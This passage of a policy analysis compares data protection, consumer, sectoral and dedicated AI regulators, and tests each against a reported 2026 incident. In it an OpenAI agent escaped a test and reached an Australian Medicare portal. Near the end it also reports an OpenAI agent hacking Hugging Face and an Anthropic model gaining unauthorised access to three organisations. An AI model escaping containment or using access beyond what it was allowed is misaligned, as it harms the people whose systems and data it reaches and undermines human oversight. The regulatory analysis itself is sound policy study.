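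Dutch parties raised doubts about the plan. The Christian Democrats asked how the AP would handle such a broad task on top of its existing work, and the right-wing party JA21 asked which authority would lead when powers overlapped. Funding is also short. The AP's budget will fall in 2027, according to Monterie (2026), in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*. El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026) noted with a colleague that the government had reserved nothing for AI supervision from 2028, in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s. over inventariseren wat nodig*.

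### Why most governments chose otherwise

Few governments have followed the Board's advice in full. Italy accepted little beyond its core. The Italian draft decree makes the Garante, which had earlier acted against ChatGPT, responsible for AI in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes, but gives most other supervision to the national cybersecurity agency. Germany rejected even the core of the advice, despite protests from its data protection authorities.

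The German government objected that the AI Act works largely like a product safety law and that data protection authorities have no experience of product regulation. The German and Dutch governments also wanted companies to keep their existing contacts. Adding AI to the authorities' full workload risks mandate drift.

The authorities reply that keeping them out doesn't remove the overlap with the GDPR. The Board therefore asked for clear cooperation procedures, and in November 2024 it told the AI Office that it was preparing guidelines on how the two laws fit together, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB response on the role of data protection authorities*. The Garante made a similar point about Italy's trial scheme for new AI systems. In its *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), the Garante objected that the draft left it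 out of trials involving personal data, although the AI Act requires its participation. It also called its funding insufficient.

The reply is convincing for AI that makes decisions about people, where privacy and AI rules raise many of the same questions. It is much weaker for advanced models, whose worst risks come from their abilities. A government could reasonably have a data protection authority oversee AI that makes decisions about people and another body oversee advanced models. The Dutch plan does roughly this, since the Commission still supervises the models.

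### The Medicare incident under a data protection authority

Medicare holds some of the most sensitive personal data in Australia, but even if Australia had put a data protection authority with GDPR powers in charge, the authority might have learned nothing about the incident in June. The GDPR requires the organisation responsible for personal data to report a leak within three days of noticing it. Here that organisation was the Australian body behind the portal, which did not know about the incident. OpenAI knew by August, but it had found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, and the reporting duty covers only leaks of personal data.

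The authority could have demanded the agent's logs and checked OpenAI's assurance about patient records for itself, which would have been valuable but slow. In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI took about six weeks to answer each of the Garante's two requests for information. Like a telecom regulator, the authority would have had to borrow engineers to find out why the agent had looked for a way in.

Privacy law has an advantage over product rules because it covers training and evaluation inside a company. But whether it applied in this case would have depended on what the files contained. If they held only statistics about medical spending, the authority would have had no case, no matter how the agent had obtained them.

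The Garante issued its order against ChatGPT ten days after the leak, which is fast for a public body but far too slow to stop an agent that was in the portal for about an hour. A data protection authority could have required safeguards in advance for agents likely to come across personal data, but it could not have set general limits on what agents may do online.

A fine would have required proof that OpenAI had processed personal data unlawfully. OpenAI would not have faced a fine under privacy law if an agent had broken into a portal and taken only anonymous tables, but it could have faced one if the agent had come across a single patient's file.

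## Competition and consumer protection authorities as AI supervisors

Competition and consumer protection authorities can act against AI companies under existing law. They enforce general bans on cartels, on abuse of market power and on deceiving customers or treating them unfairly. These bans apply in almost every industry, so a company that lies about its chatbot breaks the same law as one that lies about any other product. By contrast, a data protection authority can open a case only if personal data is involved, and a telecom regulator would need a new law.

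The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces both competition and consumer protection law. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair methods of competition and "unfair or deceptive" practices, with exceptions for banks, airlines and a few others. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim or omission was material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It doesn't have to show that anyone was misled, as the media policy campaign group Free Press (2026) explained in a comment to the agency. The FTC has already used Section 5 against several companies that made false claims about AI.

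These authorities can also make companies hand over internal documents, and the FTC can question a group of companies without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested the products for harm to children. The FTC has lawyers to read the answers, economists who can work out what a company gains by hiding a defect, and, since 2023, an office of technologists.

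### Acting case by case

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how a consumer protection authority can supervise AI. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged many customers. In December 2023 the FTC banned the company from using such systems for five years and made it delete the images and any algorithms built from them. The FTC needed no AI law to impose this severe penalty, but it did so three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system. That delay may be tolerable for false accusations in a shop, but it would not be for a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

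Consumer authorities also depend heavily on complaints. France's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control, the DGCCRF, received more than 460,000 reports from consumers in 2025 and used them to choose its targets. According to the DGCCRF's *Rapport d’activité 2025*, it checked nearly 58,000 businesses and websites and took corrective or punitive action against 26% of them, up from 21% two years earlier. Complaints work well for dangerous toys and fake discounts because buyers notice them, but consumers cannot see, and so cannot report, an AI agent escaping from a test inside a developer's computers.

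The authorities have some ways to act earlier. Companies must notify them of large mergers and wait for clearance. The American ban on unfair practices also covers conduct that is merely likely to cause substantial injury, so the FTC could in principle sue a reckless developer before an accident, though it would have to prove the danger in court. The FTC can also supervise a company in advance, but only after the company has settled a case. It can then hold the company to the settlement terms for years, often with outside audits.

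In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation of DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot's answers could be false. The authority closed the case about half a year later without a fine, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. DeepSeek has no base in the EU, and most privacy investigations of it have achieved less. But the case concerned what DeepSeek told its users, and a developer can meet a duty to warn about errors without making its model more reliable.

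### The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July 2026, sets out how Section 5 applies to companies that market AI and puts forward a broader theory of deception. Earlier FTC initiatives had mostly dealt with exaggerated claims about what AI could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

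*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a blog post by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have told users, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to do what the user asks, accurately and within the limits of the technology, so users expect truthful answers. A company that secretly trains its model towards some other aim deceives them. The FTC's example is a model that distorts factual answers to correct what its developer regards as "historical injustices".

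A company can avoid liability by telling users about the aim, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. Hallucinations, meaning false answers caused by technical limits, are not a breach in themselves, though understating how often they happen could be. Blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks raise no problem either, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026).

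If a developer secretly trained its model to favour one political party or its own products, someone ought to be able to act, and a consumer protection authority is an obvious candidate. The FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical help. This theory covers deliberate steering, but it would not cover a model that accidentally picked up a harmful goal in training, unless the developer had misled customers about that risk.

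The wording is another problem. Arnold & Porter expects companies to complain that the FTC has not clearly defined terms such as "accuracy" and "ideological objectives". The digital rights group EFF (2026) and two allied organisations argued that the FTC would end up judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, which would violate the constitutional right to free speech. They also feared that vague rules would make it easy for officials to improperly pressure developers. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that the FTC tried to stretch its mandate in 1978 by proposing limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children, and Congress responded by cutting the agency's powers.

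### The attempt to override state laws

In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump told the FTC to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI Act. The agency argues that a developer that is liable for discriminatory results will alter its model's answers to reduce the risk, and that it deceives users if it doesn't tell them, even if it is trying to comply with state law. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that federal law overrides such state laws by implication wherever the two conflict.

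Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the rules at the centre of the dispute. The FTC also objects to the replacement, because it may still leave developers liable when customers use their products to discriminate.

The privacy group EPIC replied that only Congress can override these laws, and that Congress has tried and failed to do so. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) also accuses the FTC of discouraging companies from obeying state law by threatening to sue those that do. The FTC accepts that the FTC Act contains no express override, so it has to show that the Act conflicts with state law.

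The FTC would find it hard to preempt state AI laws, because its own disclosure route removes most of the conflict. A developer could adjust its model to comply with Colorado law, say so prominently, and satisfy both governments. The FTC might answer that such adjustments are difficult to disclose fully, so state laws obstruct the purpose of federal law. A court would have to accept this argument for each state law, and it seems unlikely to do so for laws that merely require testing or transparency. Unlike the FCC, which made a similar attempt with telecom law, the FTC at least has undisputed authority over deceptive AI companies.

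Even a final version of the statement would not settle the matter, because a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), another law firm's analysis. The public could comment until 31 July, and at the end of August the official record still listed the statement as proposed, with no effective date. Developers have therefore been warned how the FTC might read the law, but they could not hold the agency to that reading.

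### The FTC after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The FTC voted 2–0 to publish the proposal. The commission typically has five members, three from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

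On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that this restriction was unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises the argument. The FTC issues binding regulations, decides cases and sues on behalf of the United States. The majority held that these are executive powers, that executive power belongs to the president, and that the president must therefore be free to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The Court overruled a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause.

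Two days later the FTC released the AI statement. President Trump had ordered it six months earlier, so the agency was already following his instructions when the ruling removed the main legal barrier to his control. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the final policy would advance "President Donald Trump's goal of expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence". An agency with that goal may still catch companies that lie to their customers, but it is harder to trust it to decide whether to hold back an important American model or investigate a developer the president favours.

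A new American AI agency would probably have the same weakness. The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Federal Reserve, which supervises banks, is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection on the same day. Congress could still require a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, before a commission acts. This would restrain the president but could also keep the commission from acting quickly in an emergency.

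### The French plan

The DGCCRF is a directorate of the economy ministry and has never been independent. The French government nevertheless wants it to coordinate AI supervision. In September 2025 the DGCCRF and the DGE published a chart of who would supervise what (DGCCRF and DGE, 2025). The DGE is the ministry's directorate for enterprises, and its job includes promoting French industry.

The chart includes no new agency. *EU AI Act Implementation* counts 17 market surveillance authorities in it and finds that three would oversee most uses of AI: the data protection authority CNIL (15 uses), the coordinator DGCCRF (14) and the media regulator Arcom (seven). The DGCCRF alone would check AI in toys and vocational training, and it would share oversight of deepfakes and manipulative AI with Arcom. The CNIL would oversee AI used in policing, border control and recruitment.

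The DGE would set strategy and represent France on the EU's AI Board, where member states discuss how to apply the Act. The DGCCRF would handle day-to-day coordination and serve as the single point of contact, as the lawyer Bossi Malafosse (2025) explains in *AI Regulation*. All 17 authorities would get most of their technical knowledge from a shared pool of experts from the national cybersecurity agency and PEReN, a government centre that analyses digital platforms.

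Sharing experts is the best part of the French plan. Germany wants one agency to be both coordinator and technical adviser, so its approach depends on whether that agency can recruit experts. France would have a consumer authority run inspections and build cases, which it already knows how to do, while engineers elsewhere examine the software. But shared experts will be of little use if 17 authorities need the same few people at the same time.

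Parliament still has to approve the arrangement, and the government removed the relevant clauses from a bill in late 2025. The DGCCRF nevertheless expects to become the coordinator and has set up a unit for data and AI. It already has a smaller role under the AI Act because, according to the law firm Bird & Bird, France named it as one of three bodies that protect fundamental rights. As in Germany, the AI Office would still supervise the most advanced models.

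### Competition and caution

Competition authorities try to keep markets open and firms under pressure to compete. With most products, this pressure gives customers lower prices and better quality. With advanced AI, it gives each developer a reason to shorten its safety tests so that it can release before its rivals. Developers might want to agree on a pause, but an agreement among rivals to hold back products can look much like a cartel.

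American courts have little sympathy for the argument that competition is dangerous. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to compete on price argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad in that profession, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who agreed with one another to delay their models could expect a similar answer, although courts are more lenient towards shared safety standards than towards limits on output or price.

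Defenders of competition law can reply that the conflict is narrower than it looks. The law lets any developer slow down on its own, and lets all of them obey another law that requires a delay. An authority can also allow an agreement between competitors if it has wider benefits. In 1999 the European Commission, which then cleared agreements in advance, let washing machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models. A monopoly would not necessarily be careful, because customers and officials would have no rival's safety record to compare with its own. The agency can also use its consumer protection powers to punish the false safety claims that a race encourages.

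This reply is sound as long as another body decides how much safety is enough. If a competition authority had to set the testing requirements itself, every strict requirement would also keep out start-ups that could not afford it, and the authority would have to weigh the danger of a model against the number of competitors in the market. A competition and consumer authority is therefore better suited to enforcing safety rules than to writing them. The French plan creates a similar conflict for the DGE, which would promote AI companies while setting the strategy for supervising them.

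### The Medicare incident under a consumer authority

Suppose Australia had put its competition and consumer authority in charge of AI before June 2026, with powers like the FTC's. The authority would have received no complaints, because neither patients nor the body behind the portal knew about the breach. It could have ordered all leading developers to report on incidents with their agents, but only if it had thought to ask. Its power to demand documents would have been valuable once it knew about the breach, because it could have obtained the agent's logs and the internal messages from the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email to the government.

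The authority's technologists could have read those logs, but they too would have needed the AI Safety Institute's help to find out whether the agent would do the same thing again.

Deciding whether a rule applied would have been the hardest part. OpenAI had sold nothing and was running the agent in-house, so a deception charge would have required a public promise, such as one that its internal agents could not reach outside systems. An unfairness charge would have required actual or likely substantial injury to consumers, which would have been hard to prove because there was no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

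The FTC could not have stopped the agent within the hour, and it could have imposed conditions in advance only if OpenAI had already settled a case about its agents. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, but it can fine one that breaks the terms of an existing order. OpenAI would therefore probably not have risked a fine for its first escaped agent, but it would have risked one for a second if it was under such an order by then.

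## Sectoral regulators as AI supervisors

Sectoral regulators judge AI by what it does in the industry they oversee. If a hospital buys software that reads lung scans, the supervisor should know how often doctors miss disease without it and what happens to the patients they miss. A medical regulator already knows this, while a telecom or consumer authority would have to ask.

Sectoral regulators can also ask how firms' AI works without waiting for an AI law, because firms already need their permission to operate or to sell certain products. A bank needs a licence, and a manufacturer needs clearance to sell most diagnostic software.

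The best argument for these agencies is that they can compare AI with whatever it replaces. Fibresolve is a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports that it misses more than four in ten cases even on good scans. But when scans are inconclusive, a patient may need surgery to remove a piece of lung, which is sometimes fatal. A program that spares some patients the operation can be worth having despite the cases it misses, though an agency that looked only at accuracy might reject it.

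The Trump administration wants to rely on sectoral regulators. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of legislative proposals published in March, said that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It favored existing regulators with subject expertise, along with industry-led standards. The proposal appears under a heading about American dominance in AI, so the administration probably also hopes for fewer rules. Relying on sectoral regulators doesn't guarantee that, though, since they can be very strict.

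The British government made a similar choice in its 2023 white paper on AI regulation. It set out five principles, including safety and fairness, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It feared that a new regulator for all sectors would cause confusion and get in the way of the existing ones.

### How the FDA reviews AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed more AI than almost any other agency in the world. It authorised its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995. By September 2026 its list had 1,614 of them, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

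The FDA can regulate software only if it is a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that this depends on whether the maker intends it for a medical purpose. Congress has excluded software for hospital administration, patient records and healthy living. It has also excluded some tools that advise doctors, provided the doctor can check the basis for the advice.

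The same language model can therefore be subject to FDA review in one product and exempt in another. General chatbots are exempt, so the FDA does not oversee their use for mental health, which may be the most common medical use of advanced AI. A researcher told an FDA committee that nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for this purpose, MedTech Dive reported.

If the software is a device, the review depends on its risk. The manufacturer of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in its purpose, technology and test results. High-risk devices need their own clinical evidence. In July 2025, 96% of the AI devices on the FDA's list had reached the market by showing equivalence, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

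This route is quick, but it lets devices reach hospitals without a clinical study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. For 505 of them, it found a study of how the device performed in clinical use, and 2.6% of these were later recalled. Another 218 had no such study, and 7.8% of those were recalled.

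The difference rests on a few dozen recalls, so it is less alarming than it looks. Devices that combined software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone, and after adjustment for such differences, the link between missing evidence and recalls was weaker and quite uncertain. The most common problem with the recalled devices was that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected. This supports the case for a sectoral regulator, because someone who knows how a radiology department works is more likely to foresee such mistakes.

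### Approving changes in advance

The FDA designed its reviews for devices that stay much the same, and a manufacturer that makes a significant change generally has to apply again. This suits a hip implant better than a program that its maker could improve every month.

The FDA therefore accepts a "predetermined change control plan" as part of a manufacturer's application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as the device stays safe and effective. The FDA accepted the first plans around 2020, and Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022.

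Fibresolve changed under such a plan. The first version, which the FDA authorised in 2024, used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Under the plan, the new version had to meet the same minimum standards as the old one, and the company had to show that it was less than ten percentage points worse.

The developers ran both versions of the program on the same 300 patients. The share of cases detected rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and the share of other patients correctly cleared rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer, acknowledge that improvements this small could be due to chance. The plan required only that the test rule out a loss of ten percentage points, and it did. That margin is generous for a program that detects fewer than half the cases, and a regulator with medical knowledge should decide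 whether it is too generous.

A change control plan closely resembles an advance ruling. The FDA agrees beforehand, on stated facts, that the manufacturer will not have to apply again for the planned changes. This works for Fibresolve because the program performs one task and doctors can eventually find out whether its answer was right. Even so, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for only 28 of the 168 AI devices it examined from 2024.

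### Generative AI in medicine

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August it published a discussion paper on how it might review them. One idea is to assess such a device somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with exams and then observation in realistic or real clinical work. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the required evidence would depend on how far the device directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

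The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that this will be easy. She writes that the agency has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it, and that the monitoring may require new legal powers.

Many of these devices will run on another company's model, which creates a harder problem. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that when that company updates the model, the device changes too, even if its manufacturer has done nothing. A change control plan is of limited use here, because the manufacturer can't describe in advance a change that someone else will make.

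As a remedy, the FDA has proposed letting model developers send it a confidential file on their models' training data, known failures and safeguards. With the developer's permission, any device manufacturer could then refer to the file in its own application. The FDA already does something similar for drugs, where a capsule maker can give the agency its recipe without revealing it to the drug company. The file would not clear the model for medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to prove that the finished device was safe.

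This is a sensible way for a sectoral regulator to learn about a model it doesn't regulate. But it depends on the developer's goodwill or on pressure from customers, so a developer that earns little from medical devices may not cooperate.

A cautious regulator can push a new technology towards uses that nobody checks. Formal FDA rules for medical devices that use generative AI could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's discussion paper also leaves open which generative AI products count as devices. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer in the field, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", and many companies stick to uses that need no review, such as administrative work.

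### What bank supervisors ask of a bank's models

Banks used statistical models to approve loans and estimate losses long before ChatGPT, and American supervisors had guidance on credit scoring models by 1997. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank supervisors replaced that guidance, along with the broader framework they had used since 2011, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

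The FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that a bank should know who is responsible for each model, check that the model works for its purpose and keep monitoring it. The bank should also keep records over the model's whole life, oversee outside vendors and have sufficiently independent staff challenge the model's results. The effort should match the model's complexity, its purpose and how much depends on it. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

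The rule about independent challenge would also suit AI developers, because the people who build a model have reasons to overlook its flaws. But the guidance is fairly soft. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will criticise a bank for departing from it only if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

The supervisors also left out generative AI and agents, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. That is an odd reason to exclude them, because banks have the least experience with these models and need the most help with them. For now, a bank has detailed guidance on its credit scoring formula but very little on an agent that moves customers' money. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage the risks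 under their general duties, and the supervisors have promised to ask for views on AI.

The FDA and bank supervisors are among the world's most experienced sectoral regulators, but they have not settled how to supervise advanced AI in their own industries.

### Models that belong to no sector

The same general-purpose model may help a bank with loan applications and a hospital with patient files, but each regulator sees only the product in its own industry. If the model itself has a flaw, the FDA can make a device manufacturer work around it, and a bank supervisor can make a bank do the same. Neither can order the developer to fix the model, so everyone outside their industries would still have the flawed version.

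Some of the most serious risks also arise before a model reaches customers. A model that can help design a pathogen may be stolen before any hospital or bank buys it. An agent may escape from a test, as one of OpenAI's did. At that stage, sectoral regulators have no product to review.

Sectoral regulators could influence AI developers through the industries they regulate. If they allowed hospitals and banks to buy only from developers that met certain safety conditions, many developers would comply to win those customers. Australia's prudential regulator already has some of this influence through the banks it supervises. But the influence extends only to models that developers want to sell to regulated industries, not to models they keep for their own use.

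The White House framework would give part of this problem to national security agencies. It recommends that Congress ensure these agencies have the technical capacity to understand the most advanced models and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting the developers. It doesn't propose letting them inspect a developer against its will or stop a training run. It would also bar the states from regulating AI development. If Congress adopted the whole framework, sectoral regulators would supervise uses of AI, and developers would face few binding rules on how they build and test their models.

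The British government conceded part of the objection in its 2024 response to comments on its white paper. It acknowledged that regulating AI by use could miss risks from the most capable general-purpose models, because the companies that deploy them are often poorly placed to find or fix the problems. It therefore set out an early case for binding duties on the models' developers.

### Whether a shared technical centre would help

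Supporters of the sectoral approach can reply that regulators could share a technical centre instead of each having their own AI laboratory. France plans to do this with a pool of experts, and Germany with a coordination centre at its telecom regulator. Engineers at a shared centre would examine a model once and pass the results to the medical regulator, the bank supervisor and anyone else who needed them.

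This reply is a good one when it comes to the uses of AI. Much of what a regulator needs to know about a model is the same in every industry, such as how easily a malicious document can take control of an agent. A shared centre would need fewer scarce engineers than separate teams would, and regulators would be less likely to reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. The medical regulator could then spend its time on medical questions.

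The centre would still need access to the models. The FDA's proposed files would be voluntary, and a bank supervisor can hardly demand that a bank hand over information its vendor refuses to disclose. Congress or another legislature could solve this by requiring developers to give the centre access to their models.

Dangers that belong to no single industry are harder to handle. Suppose the centre's engineers found that an unreleased model could break into well-protected computers. They could warn the medical regulator and the bank supervisor, who could tell hospitals and banks to improve their defences, but neither the centre nor these regulators could order the developer to secure the model or delay its release. If the law gave the centre that power, it would become an AI authority. A shared centre can therefore supply the skills that sectoral regulators lack, but not the power over developers.

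### New York's choice of a financial regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, creates an office to oversee the developers of advanced AI. The office sits inside a sectoral regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final law includes the office and lets it make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

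The office will evaluate large developers, monitor whether they comply and publish an annual report, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). Developers will report safety incidents to the department. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that the office shares enforcement with the state's attorney general and can accept a federal reporting standard in place of New York's. Accepting a federal standard could spare developers from reporting the same incident twice.

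State officials justified the choice by saying it built on what the department already had. Since 2017 the department has required banks and insurers to run cybersecurity programmes and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Its staff know how to examine a company's internal controls and what to do when a report arrives late, but they know much less about why an AI model behaves in unintended ways.

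New York's homeland security division was another candidate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the law before its final amendments, when it required developers to send the division summaries of their annual safety audits. The division's work is more closely related to the disasters the law is meant to prevent, but a financial regulator has more practice supervising companies.

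New York's arrangement differs from what the White House means by sectoral regulation. The new office will use an existing department's staff and procedures, but it will supervise AI developers whether or not any bank uses their models, so the department's knowledge of banking will be of little use to it. Because the law gives the office power over developers directly, it can supervise them even when their models belong to no sector. Whether it can hire people who understand the models will become clear only after the law takes effect. The office may not last long, since the White House framework would override state laws on AI development.

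### The Medicare incident under a sectoral regulator

Medicare is a health scheme, so a medical regulator might seem the natural supervisor. Suppose that, before June 2026, Australia had given its medical regulator responsibility for AI in health care and powers like the FDA's.

The regulator would probably have learned of the breach no sooner than the government did. The FDA makes device manufacturers report harmful events, but OpenAI's agent was not a medical device, so OpenAI would still have been free to decide when to tell anyone. Prime Minister Albanese complained about how long OpenAI took (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). An office like New York's would have given OpenAI somewhere to report, but New York's reporting duty covers incidents involving critical harm, and a breach with minor direct effects might not have qualified.

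Once it knew of the harm, the medical regulator could have judged it better than most agencies. Its staff would understand, for example, whether statistics on a rare disease in a small town could identify a patient. But the FDA's proposed tests measure whether an AI system is competent and safe in clinical work. They would not have explained the agent's behaviour, so this regulator too would have needed help from the AI Safety Institute.

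The FDA could easily have determined that device law did not apply, because the agent did not diagnose or treat anyone. The FDA itself notes that some agents used in health care fall outside that law. A bank supervisor would have had no more basis to act, unless a bank had been using the agent.

The medical regulator could not have stopped the agent either. It protects patients mainly by keeping a device off the market until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe, but OpenAI was running this agent internally and had no plan to sell it as a device.

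It also could not have punished OpenAI, which had broken no rule on medical devices. An office like New York's might have had more grounds to act, because it could have compared OpenAI's conduct with the safety framework that the RAISE Act makes developers publish. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to monitor its internal agents, the 54 days in which apparently nobody noticed the breach would have been evidence that it had broken that promise.

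## A dedicated AI authority

A dedicated AI authority supervises only AI, so it doesn't have to apply rules written for banks, radio masts or personal data to AI models. Bassini (2023) adds in *Which Governance for AI?* that existing authorities each protect a particular interest, such as privacy or fair markets, while a new one could look at AI as a whole.

The best practical argument for a dedicated authority is the shortage of AI specialists, which Germany's government cited when it kept AI supervision away from its data protection authorities. Ten specialists in one office can divide the work and check one another, which they couldn't do if each worked alone in a different agency.

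With a dedicated authority, developers would also know which agency to contact. EU privacy law relies on 27 national authorities, and Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, blames this fragmentation for slow enforcement. A court in Rome annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI because the wrong authority had imposed it.

An AI authority would also have no older mission to balance against safety. A competition authority that writes testing rules has to worry about start-ups that can't afford the tests, whereas an AI authority can put safety first, provided that the government doesn't also ask it to promote the industry.

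Sceptics of a dedicated AI authority can borrow an argument from Frank Easterbrook, an American judge who in 1996 compared internet law to a "law of the horse". People buy horses, steal them and get kicked by them, and ordinary law covers all of this without a department for horses. Similarly, an unfair loan decision is unfair whether a clerk or a program made it. The argument is convincing for most uses of AI, but much less so for advanced models, whose dangers can arise before any existing department is responsible.

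### The EU AI Office's powers

The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to such an authority. It has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Those rules require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as those from chemical weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes human control.

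Christoph describes the office's powers as three steps. First, it can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if its panel of 60 independent scientists raises an alarm, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it then finds a breach or a serious risk, it can make the developer fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini pointed out in The Next Web that a developer can be fined just for refusing information or blocking a test.

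The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the office broad powers to test models. The office can ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers set during training. It can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, and make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the testers. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, before it opens formal proceedings.

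The European Commission calls private compliance dialogues with developers a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If a developer offers to deal with a risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that it will take no further action. This gives the developer some certainty, though less than a binding ruling would. The Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks its promise or supplied misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

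### First steps against OpenAI and Anthropic

Before August the office had to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reported. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that by late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act.

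In October it became public that the EU AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The office sent both companies further questions because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

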